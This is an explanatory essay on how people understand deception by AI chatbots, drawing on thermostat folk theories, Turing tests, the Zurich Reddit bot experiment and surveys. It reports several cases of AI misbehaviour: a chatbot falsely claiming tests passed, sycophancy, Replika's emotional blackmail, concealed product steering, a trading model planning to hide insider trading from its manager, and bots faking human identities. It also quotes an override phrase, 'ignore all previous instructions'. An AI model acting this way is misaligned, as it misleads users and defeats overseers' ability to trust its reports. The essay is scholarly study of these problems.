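# What people believe about deception by AI, and how far those beliefs trail what AI can do

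## What a mental model is, and what counts as deception by a machine

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Few users have studied how they work. Most rely on ideas borrowed from something familiar, perhaps a search engine, a friend or a salesman, and those ideas affect whether people check an answer, notice a sales pitch or believe a program's expressions of affection. Psychologists, anthropologists, marketing scholars and computer scientists have each studied parts of this, often in separate literatures, and they do not always use terms the same way, "deception" least of all.

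A mental model is a person's working idea of how something operates, which they use to predict what it will do. A folk theory is a mental model that many non-experts share and have built from experience, conversation and media rather than training.

### A wrong theory that works

For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents about their heating. In the systems he described, the furnace runs at one constant rate, and the thermostat switches it on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough, so turning the dial to 85°F does not get the room to 68°F any sooner. Many people think it does, because they treat the dial as a valve that controls how strongly heat flows. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared it to a car's gas pedal. Of the twelve people Kempton interviewed in detail, two gave this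 valve theory in full and at least three more gave part of it. From those interviews and two small studies by others, he estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least some of the theory. The data are thin, but the estimate is probably reasonable.

The valve theory is wrong about how a thermostat works, but it predicts fairly well. People who hold it expect a higher setting to burn more fuel, and it does, because a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. They expect to have to turn the dial up in colder weather, and in many houses they do, because draughts and uneven heating chill some of the rooms. When they come home to a cold house, they set the dial too high and then turn it back, which does make them comfortable sooner because the walls and furniture are still cold when the air reaches the right temperature. The more accurate theory can also lead people to wrong conclusions.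 One woman told Kempton that her husband, who understood that the furnace switches itself on and off, wrongly insisted that turning the heating down at night saved no fuel. The drawbacks of the valve theory are mostly that people adjust the dial a lot and waste some fuel when they forget to turn it back down.

People form theories about chatbots in much the same way. *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, uses the phrase "theory of machine" for beliefs about how an intelligent system works and what it will do next. In an experiment it describes, people made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one, and less when the explanation suggested that the advice was poor. So their beliefs respond to evidence, at least when the evidence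 appears in the conversation.

Chatbots differ from thermostats in two ways that matter for deception. First, a company may well profit when customers misunderstand its chatbot, whereas nobody makes money from a householder's confusion about a dial. Second, a thermostat stays the same for decades, but chatbots change so quickly that a theory of them that served someone well two years ago may now be out of date, even if that person made no mistake.

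### How a language model is made

Most current chatbots run on a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers make one in roughly three steps.

Developers first train the program to predict text. It goes through an enormous amount of text and, at each point, predicts the next word or piece of a word. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, usually billions of them, to make the correct continuation more probable. After enough repetition, the program can continue almost any kind of text, whether a recipe, a legal brief or a con man's pitch. Next, the developers train it on examples of the behaviour they want, typically requests paired with good replies. It begins to answer questions, where before it might have continued a question with more questions. Finally, people or other AI models rate its answers, and further training makes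 the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Where possible, developers also use automatic checks in this last step, such as testing whether a piece of code runs.

The first step rewards likely text, not truth itself. Likely text is often true, which is why the method works as well as it does. The ratings create a different problem, because raters are people and people like agreement. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, point to a growing discussion of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A company that runs a chatbot can also give it written instructions that users never see. None of this involves looking up a stored answer, though many chatbots can also search the web. Pollsters have asked the public what it thinks chatbots are doing.

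### Four ways to mislead

The simplest kind of deception is a false statement. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on auditing AI systems, gives the example of a chatbot that writes "I ran the code and the tests passed" when it has run nothing.

A program can also pass for a human. In May 2018 Google played a recording of Duplex, a voice program, booking an appointment at a hair salon. Natale (2021) recounts in *Deceitful Media*, a history of AI and illusion, that the synthetic voice had pauses and hesitations to make it sound more credible, and that the salon's employee apparently took it for a person. Some commentators called this deliberate deception. Others suspected that Google had doctored the demonstration, since the recording had no background noise and the businesses never gave their names.

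A system can also give a false appearance of feeling, which matters most with AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) cite reports that the companion app Replika used emotional blackmail to keep people talking and to sell them upgrades. They rank designs by how much a system claims for itself, from a robot that reminds people it is only a robot, near the bottom, to a chatbot that claims emotions and a lasting self, at the top. They call such a claim of selfhood an outright lie "at present", but also say they are agnostic about whether AI could be sentient. These positions are in tension, because the appearance of feeling is false only if the feeling is absent. Much of the worry about companions remains even if that question is left open,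 because a company can use displays of affection to sell things whether or not the feeling is real.

The fourth kind is a hidden aim, which may deceive people even when every sentence is true. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which chatbots steered people towards particular products. When the researchers instructed the model to conceal its persuasive intent, only 9.5% of participants detected the bias. People largely stuck with their choices after learning how the chatbot had persuaded them.

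The four kinds often occur together, but they need different defences. A disclosure (a notice telling people they are dealing with an AI) directly addresses the second kind. It does very little about the first or the fourth. Replika users, for example, have usually known from the start that Replika is software.

### Does the machine have to mean it?

A broad traditional definition of deception is causing someone to believe something false. Many people would add that the deceiver must intend to do so, and researchers disagree about whether machines must meet that condition too.

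Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. They borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body, which it cannot control. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude, and she would play differently against a different opponent. Only the poker player is deceiving in the strategic sense. Changing the circumstances can help distinguish strategy from habit. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Researchers can run a similar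 test on a language model by changing what it has been told and checking whether its misleading answer changes to match.

Some researchers use a weaker test and ask only whether the model states something it represents as false, whatever the purpose. Both tests require establishing what the model "believes", which Smith and colleagues think is hard and, for current models, possibly not even well defined. If a prompt casts the model as a dishonest character, its false statements may be play-acting. Other prompts seem to change what the model represents as true, in which case a statement that looks like a lie matches what the model "believes".

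Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, are warier still. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and compare research on scheming by AI with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts lost credibility when the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed his own recordings and saw that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the chimp. Summerfield and colleagues accept that models can deceive when told to, and that there is some evidence that they do so unprompted. In one simulation, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip, and its written reasoning then included a plan to hide this from its manager. They ask for proper control conditions, and for less talk of a machine's beliefs and wishes where the evidence does not support it.

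Fogliato and colleagues count any material misrepresentation by a chatbot as deception, whether or not it is intended. A chatbot misrepresents when it conveys something that conflicts with the facts supplied for the test, or claims more certainty than those facts support. The misrepresentation is material if correcting it would plausibly make a real difference to what the user understands, relies on or decides. Omissions count if they leave a false impression, but clearly signalled fiction does not. They reject an intent test for the practical reason that nobody can determine intent from a transcript.

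This gives auditors something to score, but it shifts the disagreement from what the machine meant to where a misleading impression begins. Fogliato and colleagues had three AI models judge the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5. The share judged free of deception ranged from 80% to 95%, depending on the judge. Two of the judges had pass rates within two percentage points of each other, but of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10. One was stricter about mild concessions under pressure from the user, and the other about plain factual lapses.

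The Microsoft definition seems more useful to a person deciding whether to trust an answer. A customer who buys the wrong product because of a chatbot's answer is harmed whether or not the chatbot had a theory of her mind. Intent matters for predicting what a system will do next, especially when it has reason to hide. Smith and colleagues argue that developers can measure sycophancy and train against it in the ordinary way, whereas a system that deceives strategically might try to defeat the measurement. With hidden aims, the intent is often easier to find because it belongs to whoever wrote the system's instructions.

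### Banal deception

Natale thinks both camps look for deception in too few places. His term "banal deception" covers ordinary design features that draw on people's habits of perception, such as a warm voice, a name or the word "I". These features work because of anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things that are not human. Designers include them deliberately, and users benefit because a voice assistant is easier to live with if they can treat it a bit like a person. A bare voice or a line of text also leaves users room to imagine the rest. Users mostly don't think of this as deception. People wish Alexa goodnight knowing that it does not sleep, and in that sense they take part in their own deception, much as a cinema audience does.

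Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, cites research on Replika users who became strongly attached to the chatbot even though they fully understood it was software. These users are the best evidence for his idea, but they also pose its biggest difficulty, because if they believe nothing false, then nobody has deceived them on the traditional definition. Natale anticipates a related objection, that he stretches the word to cover normal perception. He replies that deception comes in degrees and that its consequences are what matter. A cute companion is harmless enough until the company behind it uses the attachment to influence how people vote. He seems right about the ethics, though "deception" may still be the wrong word for the mildest cases.

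The idea that users take part can also lead to blaming them. Narwane and colleagues apply it to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. The parents contend that ChatGPT became their son's main source of companionship and discouraged him from seeking help from people around him. Narwane and colleagues hope that users who see their own part in such a relationship can withdraw from it, but concede that children are less able to.

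### Recognising a tactic and a motive

Advertising researchers have studied what helps people resist persuasion for thirty years. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had left out what the audience knows. People learn over time what persuaders want and how they try to get it, and they use that knowledge to cope with persuasion. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe two parts of this knowledge, familiarity with common tactics and assumptions about what the marketer hopes to achieve by them. Someone who recognises both the tactic and the motive should resist better than someone who recognises neither.

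*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* pooled 61 papers and found that disclosing sponsorship increased people's persuasion knowledge and resistance, and lowered their opinion of the brand. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), another meta-analysis, found results that generally pointed the same way but varied considerably from study to study.

This kind of knowledge is harder to apply to a chatbot. A salesman's motive is obvious from his job, but someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine has no particular reason to suppose that it is meant to sell anything. In the shopping experiments, about 18% of people correctly detected the bias when the chatbot was persuading them without special instructions to hide it. An explicit label raised that to 35.1%. The researchers suspect that participants read the information about sponsorship but did not connect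 it with bias in the advice. If so, a notice that reads only "this is an AI" would probably help even less, since it mentions no motive.

### What it means for beliefs to trail

Lag is the time between when an AI system is first documented doing something and when the public learns that it can. Both dates are hard to fix. Google's Duplex demonstration could mark the start for machines that pass as human on the telephone, but people disputed whether it was genuine. The end date depends on what share of people must know before the public counts as knowing, since people learn at different times.

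"Coming to know" also covers three things, each of which can trail what AI can do by a different amount. A person can hear that AI has an ability, understand it well enough to predict when it will matter, and act on that understanding when the time comes. Surveys like those pollsters have repeated since 2022 track the first well. Measuring the second requires questions that ask people to predict or explain. Measuring the third requires an in-situ test, which stages the real situation unannounced and records what people do, because what they say they would do is a poor substitute.

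Bill, one of Kempton's interviewees, went through all three with his thermostat. Someone had explained the device to him once or twice, but he had forgotten the explanation. When questioned in the interview, he worked out that his parents' heating must switch itself on and off according to the room's temperature. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten this too and had probably gone back to using the dial as he always had.

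## ELIZA and GPT-4.5: can people tell a machine from a person?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that conversed by typewriter in the manner of a psychotherapist. He thought people made far too much of it. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) tried to explain how the program worked plainly enough that readers would stop marvelling at it. Once people understand a program, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away".

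### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA works from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. The longest script Weizenbaum had tried had about 50 keywords. Suppose someone types "You are very helpful."

1. The program scans the sentence from left to right and finds the keyword "you".
2. During the scan it swaps the pronouns, so that "you" becomes "I". The text now reads "I are very helpful".
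3. It tries to split the text with the patterns attached to that keyword. One pattern needs the words "I remind you of", which are not there. The next needs only "I are", with anything before or after. That one fits, and it isolates "very helpful".
4. It drops the isolated words into a template attached to the pattern and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

Each time the same pattern fits, ELIZA uses the next template on the list, so it doesn't repeat itself too soon. Some keywords also take priority over others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" ranks above "I" because Weizenbaum thought people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind. ELIZA can then ask who in particular the user is thinking of.

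If a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints something like "Please go on", or it reuses an earlier remark that contained the word "my". In the sample conversation Weizenbaum published, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA responds by printing a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend the user mentioned at the start. The program had only stored the earlier sentence and printed it back with the pronouns changed, but the reply reads like a therapist's insight.

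Playing a therapist helped ELIZA a great deal in seeming to understand people. If a psychiatrist hears about a long boat ride and replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist knows what boats are and has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum saw that ELIZA's users did the same, crediting the program with background knowledge and reasoning that they had supplied themselves.

### Being fooled and being affected

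Weizenbaum reported that some people who tried ELIZA were "very hard to convince" that it was not human. Others knew it was a program and still wanted to be alone with it, which gave IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* its title. In a much-repeated story, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged at the invasion of her privacy when he mentioned that he could read the logs of all the conversations.

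The secretary in that story need not have believed anything false, though people often tell it to show how easily ELIZA deceived its users. Someone who is furious that a colleague has read her diary doesn't have to think the diary is alive. The story is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people will confide in a program they know to be a program, and Weizenbaum's explanation would not have changed that.

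"The ELIZA effect" came to mean the tendency to credit simple programs with human qualities such as understanding or empathy. The phrase covers both the people who took ELIZA for a human and the people who knew it was a program and confided in it anyway. The first group casts doubt on "I would notice", the belief that a machine could not pass for a person in conversation with me. The second casts doubt on "once I know, I am safe", the belief that a machine loses its influence over me as soon as I recognise it. Researchers have tested "I would notice" many times.

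### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. If judges cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run a series of these tests, with ELIZA as a benchmark.

Jones and Bergen's early tests gave each judge a single partner, human or machine. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in at most 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people and 22% for ELIZA. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the figure for GPT-4 was 54%. Other researchers turned the idea into an online game with more than 1.5 million players. Players who chatted with a bot for two minutes recognised it 60%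 of the time, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues report in *Who are you?* (2026).

A judge who talks to only one partner can compare that partner only with a general idea of how people talk. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, therefore used Turing's three-party version of the test. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each judge held two text conversations side by side, one with a human and one with a machine, and after at most five minutes said which was the human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

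Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the judge that they were human. In some games they added a persona, a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture and doesn't try very hard. They told the models using this persona to write mostly fewer than five words per reply, use a little slang, leave out full stops at the end of sentences and show only limited knowledge of the world. The software also delayed each message by roughly the time a person would take to type it.

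Share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human:

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

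Judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. They had a definite idea of how a human chats, and the model matched it better than the actual humans did. The undergraduates could ask about campus slang and lunch spots, but most still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

The judges chose the real person over ELIZA about three times in four, which shows that they were paying attention. Many who picked ELIZA did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. "I don't think AI would be so rude", one wrote. People who have learned from ChatGPT what machines sound like expect them to be polite, fluent and well informed, and ELIZA, a crude program from the 1960s, is none of those things. The same expectation probably explains much of the persona's success. A few paragraphs of instructions raised GPT-4.5's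 success rate from 36% to 73% by removing the manner that people associate with chatbots.

Judges made small talk about daily activities or personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined. Asking about human experiences or the weather worked worst. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few tried either. They mostly based their verdicts on writing style and the flow of the conversation, and some could offer only a gut feeling. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something, since a language model has to feign ignorance.

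The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people tell a machine from a person. In the 2023 test, people who knew more about language models and had played more games were more accurate. In 2025, neither self-reported knowledge nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference across the two groups.

### Why the usual cues fail

A cue is useful only if people and machines differ on it, and stays useful only if it is hard to fake. Most of the cues people rely on fail one of these conditions, and some fail both.

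The clearest demonstration that people struggle to tell AI writing from human writing comes from *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022). In the study, 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings, some written by people and others by language models of the time. In the main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Paying them for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

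Participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict, so they seem to have shared some wrong ideas. They took grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, although profiles with these features were less likely to be machine-made. They took mentions of family and the word "I" as signs of a human writer, but these were equally common in human and AI profiles. They correctly associated repetition and nonsense with AI, and a rule that used only those two signs would have been right 58.8% of the time. Participants did worse because they also relied on misleading signs.

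Jakesch and colleagues then exploited these habits. They trained software to predict which profiles people would take for human, and used it to select among machine-made ones. Participants judged the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people. Jones and Bergen later found a similar reversal in live conversation. Warmth, contractions and stories about family are common in the text that language models learn from, so a model can produce them as easily as anything else.

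### What a better reader can catch

The machines still leave traces that software can detect. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from the 2025 Turing test. The human judges had been right in 54.6% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in wording, was right in 89.4% when it read only the witnesses' messages. Two newer language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were right in about 78% and 76%.

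The persona also made the language-model judges much less accurate. Both were right more than 90% of the time when the machine had no persona and less than 60% when it had one, while people fell from 68.5% to 39.9%. The persona barely affected GPTZero's accuracy, but GPTZero did poorly on ELIZA, whose text does not come from a language model. So the transcripts contained evidence of which speaker was the machine, but much of it was statistical, and a person in a five-minute chat has no obvious way to detect it. The automatic judges may also have had an unfair advantage, because the language models among them were newer than the systems they were judging and may have been trained on similar text.

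Some people, however, are very good at spotting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid readers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of 300 non-fiction articles, half of which were machine-written. Five of the readers used language models heavily for writing and editing. They had received no training or feedback, but their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. They looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions.

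Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing did no better than chance in the first batch. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. They still rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experts' 4.39, which suggests that for most people confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI and correct grammar as a sign of a human author.

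This is the best evidence in favour of "I would notice", but it has limits. Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader and then recruited four more with similar habits, so the result shows what skilled readers can do, not how common they are. The five voting together are also more reliable than any one of them. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles written by OpenAI's o1-pro, then a new model, and none when o1-pro was instructed to sound more human. The group's vote still caught all of the articles written under that instruction.

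Experience helped a lot here but little in the Turing test, probably in large part because the articles were longer. An article of several hundred words gives a model's telltale habits many more chances to show than a handful of five-word messages does. The kind of experience may also matter, since someone who edits a model's prose every day learns its habits in a way that someone who asks it for recipes does not. This knowledge can be limited to certain models. One expert, who had never used Claude, did noticeably worse on its articles than on those by OpenAI's models.

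A harder case is a machine that imitates somebody the judge knows. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and tested it on 20 of that researcher's friends and colleagues. These judges picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In another 10 rounds, judges chose between the system and a friend impersonating the researcher, and they picked the system in 7. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but with so few rounds we can conclude little about how good the imitation was.

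Cloned voices, which software makes from recordings of a real person, could bring the same problem to the telephone. Pauses and hesitations made Google's Duplex sound more human, just as missing full stops made the 19-year-old persona seem more human. Designers can add these pauses at will, so they don't prove that a speaker is human.

### The bots on r/ChangeMyView

The judges in the Turing tests, like the readers of the profiles and articles, knew that some of what they saw might come from a machine. People get no such warning in ordinary life, so those experiments were a generous test of the belief "I would notice". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a test much closer to ordinary conditions on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and anyone whose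 mind changes awards the commenter a "delta".

In the experiment described in the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model chose between them in a knockout tournament, and an account posing as an ordinary user posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. In one version, a model first read the poster's history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics to tailor the reply. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content. The draft reports that 9% to 18% of the bots' comments earned deltas, depending on the version, compared with 3% of people's comments. These figures need some caution because the researchers had to drop more than half of the 1,061 posts after users deleted them, and the human figure includes everyone who replied, however little effort they made.

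Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed 1,532 of the bots' comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. The bots claimed an identity in 43% of these comments, appealed to personal experience in 65%, and cited formal credentials in only 4%. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jakesch's participants had taken first-person stories as a sign of a human author, so the false claims could make the bots seem human as well as support their arguments.

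According to the draft, users "never raised concerns" that the comments might come from AI. The Zurich team is the only source for this, and some users may have had suspicions they didn't voice. On a forum with strict rules about civility, someone who suspected a bot might have kept quiet or moved on. Still, these were practised debaters reading paragraphs of a couple of hundred words, and over four months none of them apparently challenged an account as a machine. This counts against people's belief that they would notice an AI, and the evidence comes from the setting that matters most.

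The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, after finishing it, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules against AI comments but argued that the question was important enough to justify it, and that the study would have been unfeasible if they had disclosed the use of AI. Few people outside the university seem to have been persuaded. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the work, saying it had produced important insights at minimal risk. After Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal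 Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about the effect on the forum, since people may not argue in good faith with strangers they suspect of being bots. Tests in real settings can do this kind of harm because people who learn about one afterwards may trust each other less.

The experiment did not test the belief "once I know, I am safe", because nobody knew AI was involved before awarding a delta. Readers of Retraction Watch's report disagreed about that belief in the comments. One wrote that they would become "unpersuadable" if AI became common in such discussions. Another asked why it mattered who had written the words if the words had worked. Both were guessing, but experiments can measure whether a label weakens an argument. The shopping experiments give some reason to doubt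 the first reader, since participants mostly kept what they had chosen after learning how a chatbot had steered them.

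## What people think happens inside a chatbot

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults some questions about how chatbots work. They weighted the sample to represent the country and reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Searchlight's analysis dealt mostly with attitudes to AI, but the institute published the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) examines the answers about how chatbots work.

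The pollsters asked what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. The most popular answer, at 45%, was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 28% chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned", which Mishra counts as correct. A further 21% thought the AI follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word-guessing and 44% choosing the database.

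Frequent users were more likely to know how AI learns to write. Overall, 39% of people correctly chose reading huge amounts of text, while a third thought programmers had written down rules. But users were no more likely than non-users to know that "hallucination" means an AI making things up. About half of each group did, and 21% of the sample thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. It is not so surprising that using a chatbot teaches people little about how it works, because they see only finished text, which looks much the same whether a program fetched it or composed it.

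There are two reasons to be cautious about the 45%. The four shares add up to 100%, so the pollsters apparently offered no "don't know" option, and 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot, so many people must have guessed. The database answer is also partly right, since many chatbots can search the web before they reply, and someone who has seen one do so might reasonably choose it as the closest option.

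When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults a few weeks later, most said they had a basic understanding or working knowledge of AI. People can fairly make that modest claim and still be wrong about how AI works, much as Kempton's householders could run their heating while misunderstanding how it worked.

### A database that people only half trust

Mishra worries that people who imagine a lookup will trust chatbots too much because they will think the answers are verified facts. This is plausible, but the same poll gives some reason to doubt it. About 51% of respondents knew that AI can make things up. Even if everyone who chose word-guessing knew this, at least 23% of the sample knew it and chose one of the other three mechanisms. Some of them probably guessed the right answer to the hallucination question. But when Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans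 in March how often they can trust information from AI, 76% said hardly ever or only some of the time.

People may think the database is bad, or they may never have connected the two pieces of knowledge. Bill, for example, had heard how his thermostat worked but kept turning the dial as before. Distrust doesn't stop people from using AI either, as 51% told Quinnipiac that they use it for research.

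For a lot of that research, the database idea works well enough. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, found what their title states, so someone who treats a chatbot as a database will often learn what they hoped to learn. The idea fails when the chatbot lacks the information, because a database would return nothing, whereas a language model often produces an answer anyway. A marketing manager told Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, that she had asked ChatGPT for a list of current thought leaders in her industry and got some real people and some who did not exist.

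### Where the ideas come from

Researchers have also run focus groups to learn how people reason about chatbots, which a poll with four options can't show. In one such study, *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) found that laypeople form theories of chatbots by interpreting terms they have heard, such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. These theories cover where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like and what to expect of it, and they affect how people use it.

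Neither talking to a chatbot nor comparing it with a familiar object is a good way to learn about deception. A conversation shows what the chatbot wrote but not what a company instructed it to write. People who compare it with a familiar object assume it has the same motives, or the same lack of them, so someone who thinks of a chatbot as an encyclopedia won't expect it to try to sell them anything.

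CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, which draws on interviews in the United States and India, reports that people had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information, so they fell back on words like "thinking" and "reading". This makes it hard to count how many people believe chatbots have minds, because someone who says ChatGPT "thinks" may mean it literally or may just lack a better verb.

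People may also trust a chatbot more when they have a simple picture of how it works. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) reports 21 interviews about chatbots and the services around them. People had a simpler and more consistent picture of systems like ChatGPT's than of systems like Google Gemini's, and they trusted systems like ChatGPT's more. The study attributes the greater trust to the simpler picture. That may be right, but interviews can't rule out other explanations. For example, people could be wary of Google because it already holds a lot of their data.

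### When people call it lying

Zhan and colleagues interviewed 12 ChatGPT users in early 2024. Nine of them said that ChatGPT has no consciousness and so does not deceive on purpose. "It hasn't lied to me", a robotics engineer said. "I take it as incompetence." So most of these users judged deception by intent, a test that the Microsoft auditors had rejected as unworkable.

The 12 came from a larger survey of 220 people in Britain and the United States. Zhan and colleagues recruited only people who reported receiving deceptive responses from ChatGPT, and gave them a list of what could count as deception. About 54% chose oversimplification, 47% outdated information and 16% fabricated stories. Few people would call an outdated answer deceptive without prompting, so the survey is better evidence of which faults users notice than of how many feel deceived. After these experiences, 54% kept using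 ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

Blaming a chatbot's errors on incompetence affects how people protect themselves. An incompetent source can be wrong in any direction, so it makes sense to check whatever matters, and nine of the interviewees decided whether to check in roughly this way. This works for honest mistakes on familiar subjects, but less well when users can't judge the answer. A solicitor who checked almost everything admitted that on unfamiliar matters he would take ChatGPT's response "as the truth". Blaming incompetence also gives users no reason to look for errors that consistently favour someone.

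In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the fault does favour someone. They looked at "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer people towards things they would not otherwise choose. Their 34 participants, all chatbot users aged 18 to 29, read 11 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but one contained a manipulative element. The researchers did not tell participants this, but they asked each time whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, which gave participants more warning than chatbot users normally get.

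Participants usually spotted the blatant cases. Of the 34, 31 objected when a chatbot added a list of Amazon products to its answer about bedroom lighting, and 29 objected when a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 17 noticed anything wrong with exaggerated praise, and only 19 with a padded answer that prolonged the conversation. Participants who missed these took them for good manners or thoroughness. In one scenario, a user says they have stopped taking their medication, and the chatbot congratulates them on their spiritual courage. One participant called the reply "heart-warming" and felt deceived only after considering the more responsible alternative.

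The paper reports that participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 comparisons (83%), but also that the average person recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns (68%). These overall results don't agree. The counts for individual patterns seem too low to add up to 310, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what people noticed unaided. The higher one may include people who agreed after the interviewer explained the pattern. Participants' ratings of their own AI knowledge had no consistent relation to how many patterns they spotted.

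In 57 of the 310 cases, participants recognized that a reply was manipulative but preferred it anyway. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

Some participants thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them, while others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group agreed that it has no inner life but still described its replies in terms of care or disappointment. Shi and colleagues suggest that people who see an intention to persuade may lower their guard, as they might with a friendly person. They did not measure this, and it seems to conflict with research on persuasion knowledge, in which recognising a motive helps people resist. They also suggest, more convincingly, that people who deny that the system has any intentions may miss subtle manipulation. One participant described a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact" that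 left "no room for deception or manipulation".

### What each idea predicts

The table shows whether someone who took each of five ideas literally would expect each kind of deception. The entries are deductions, not survey results, and real people mix the ideas.

| Idea of the chatbot | False statement | Passing as human | False feeling | Hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
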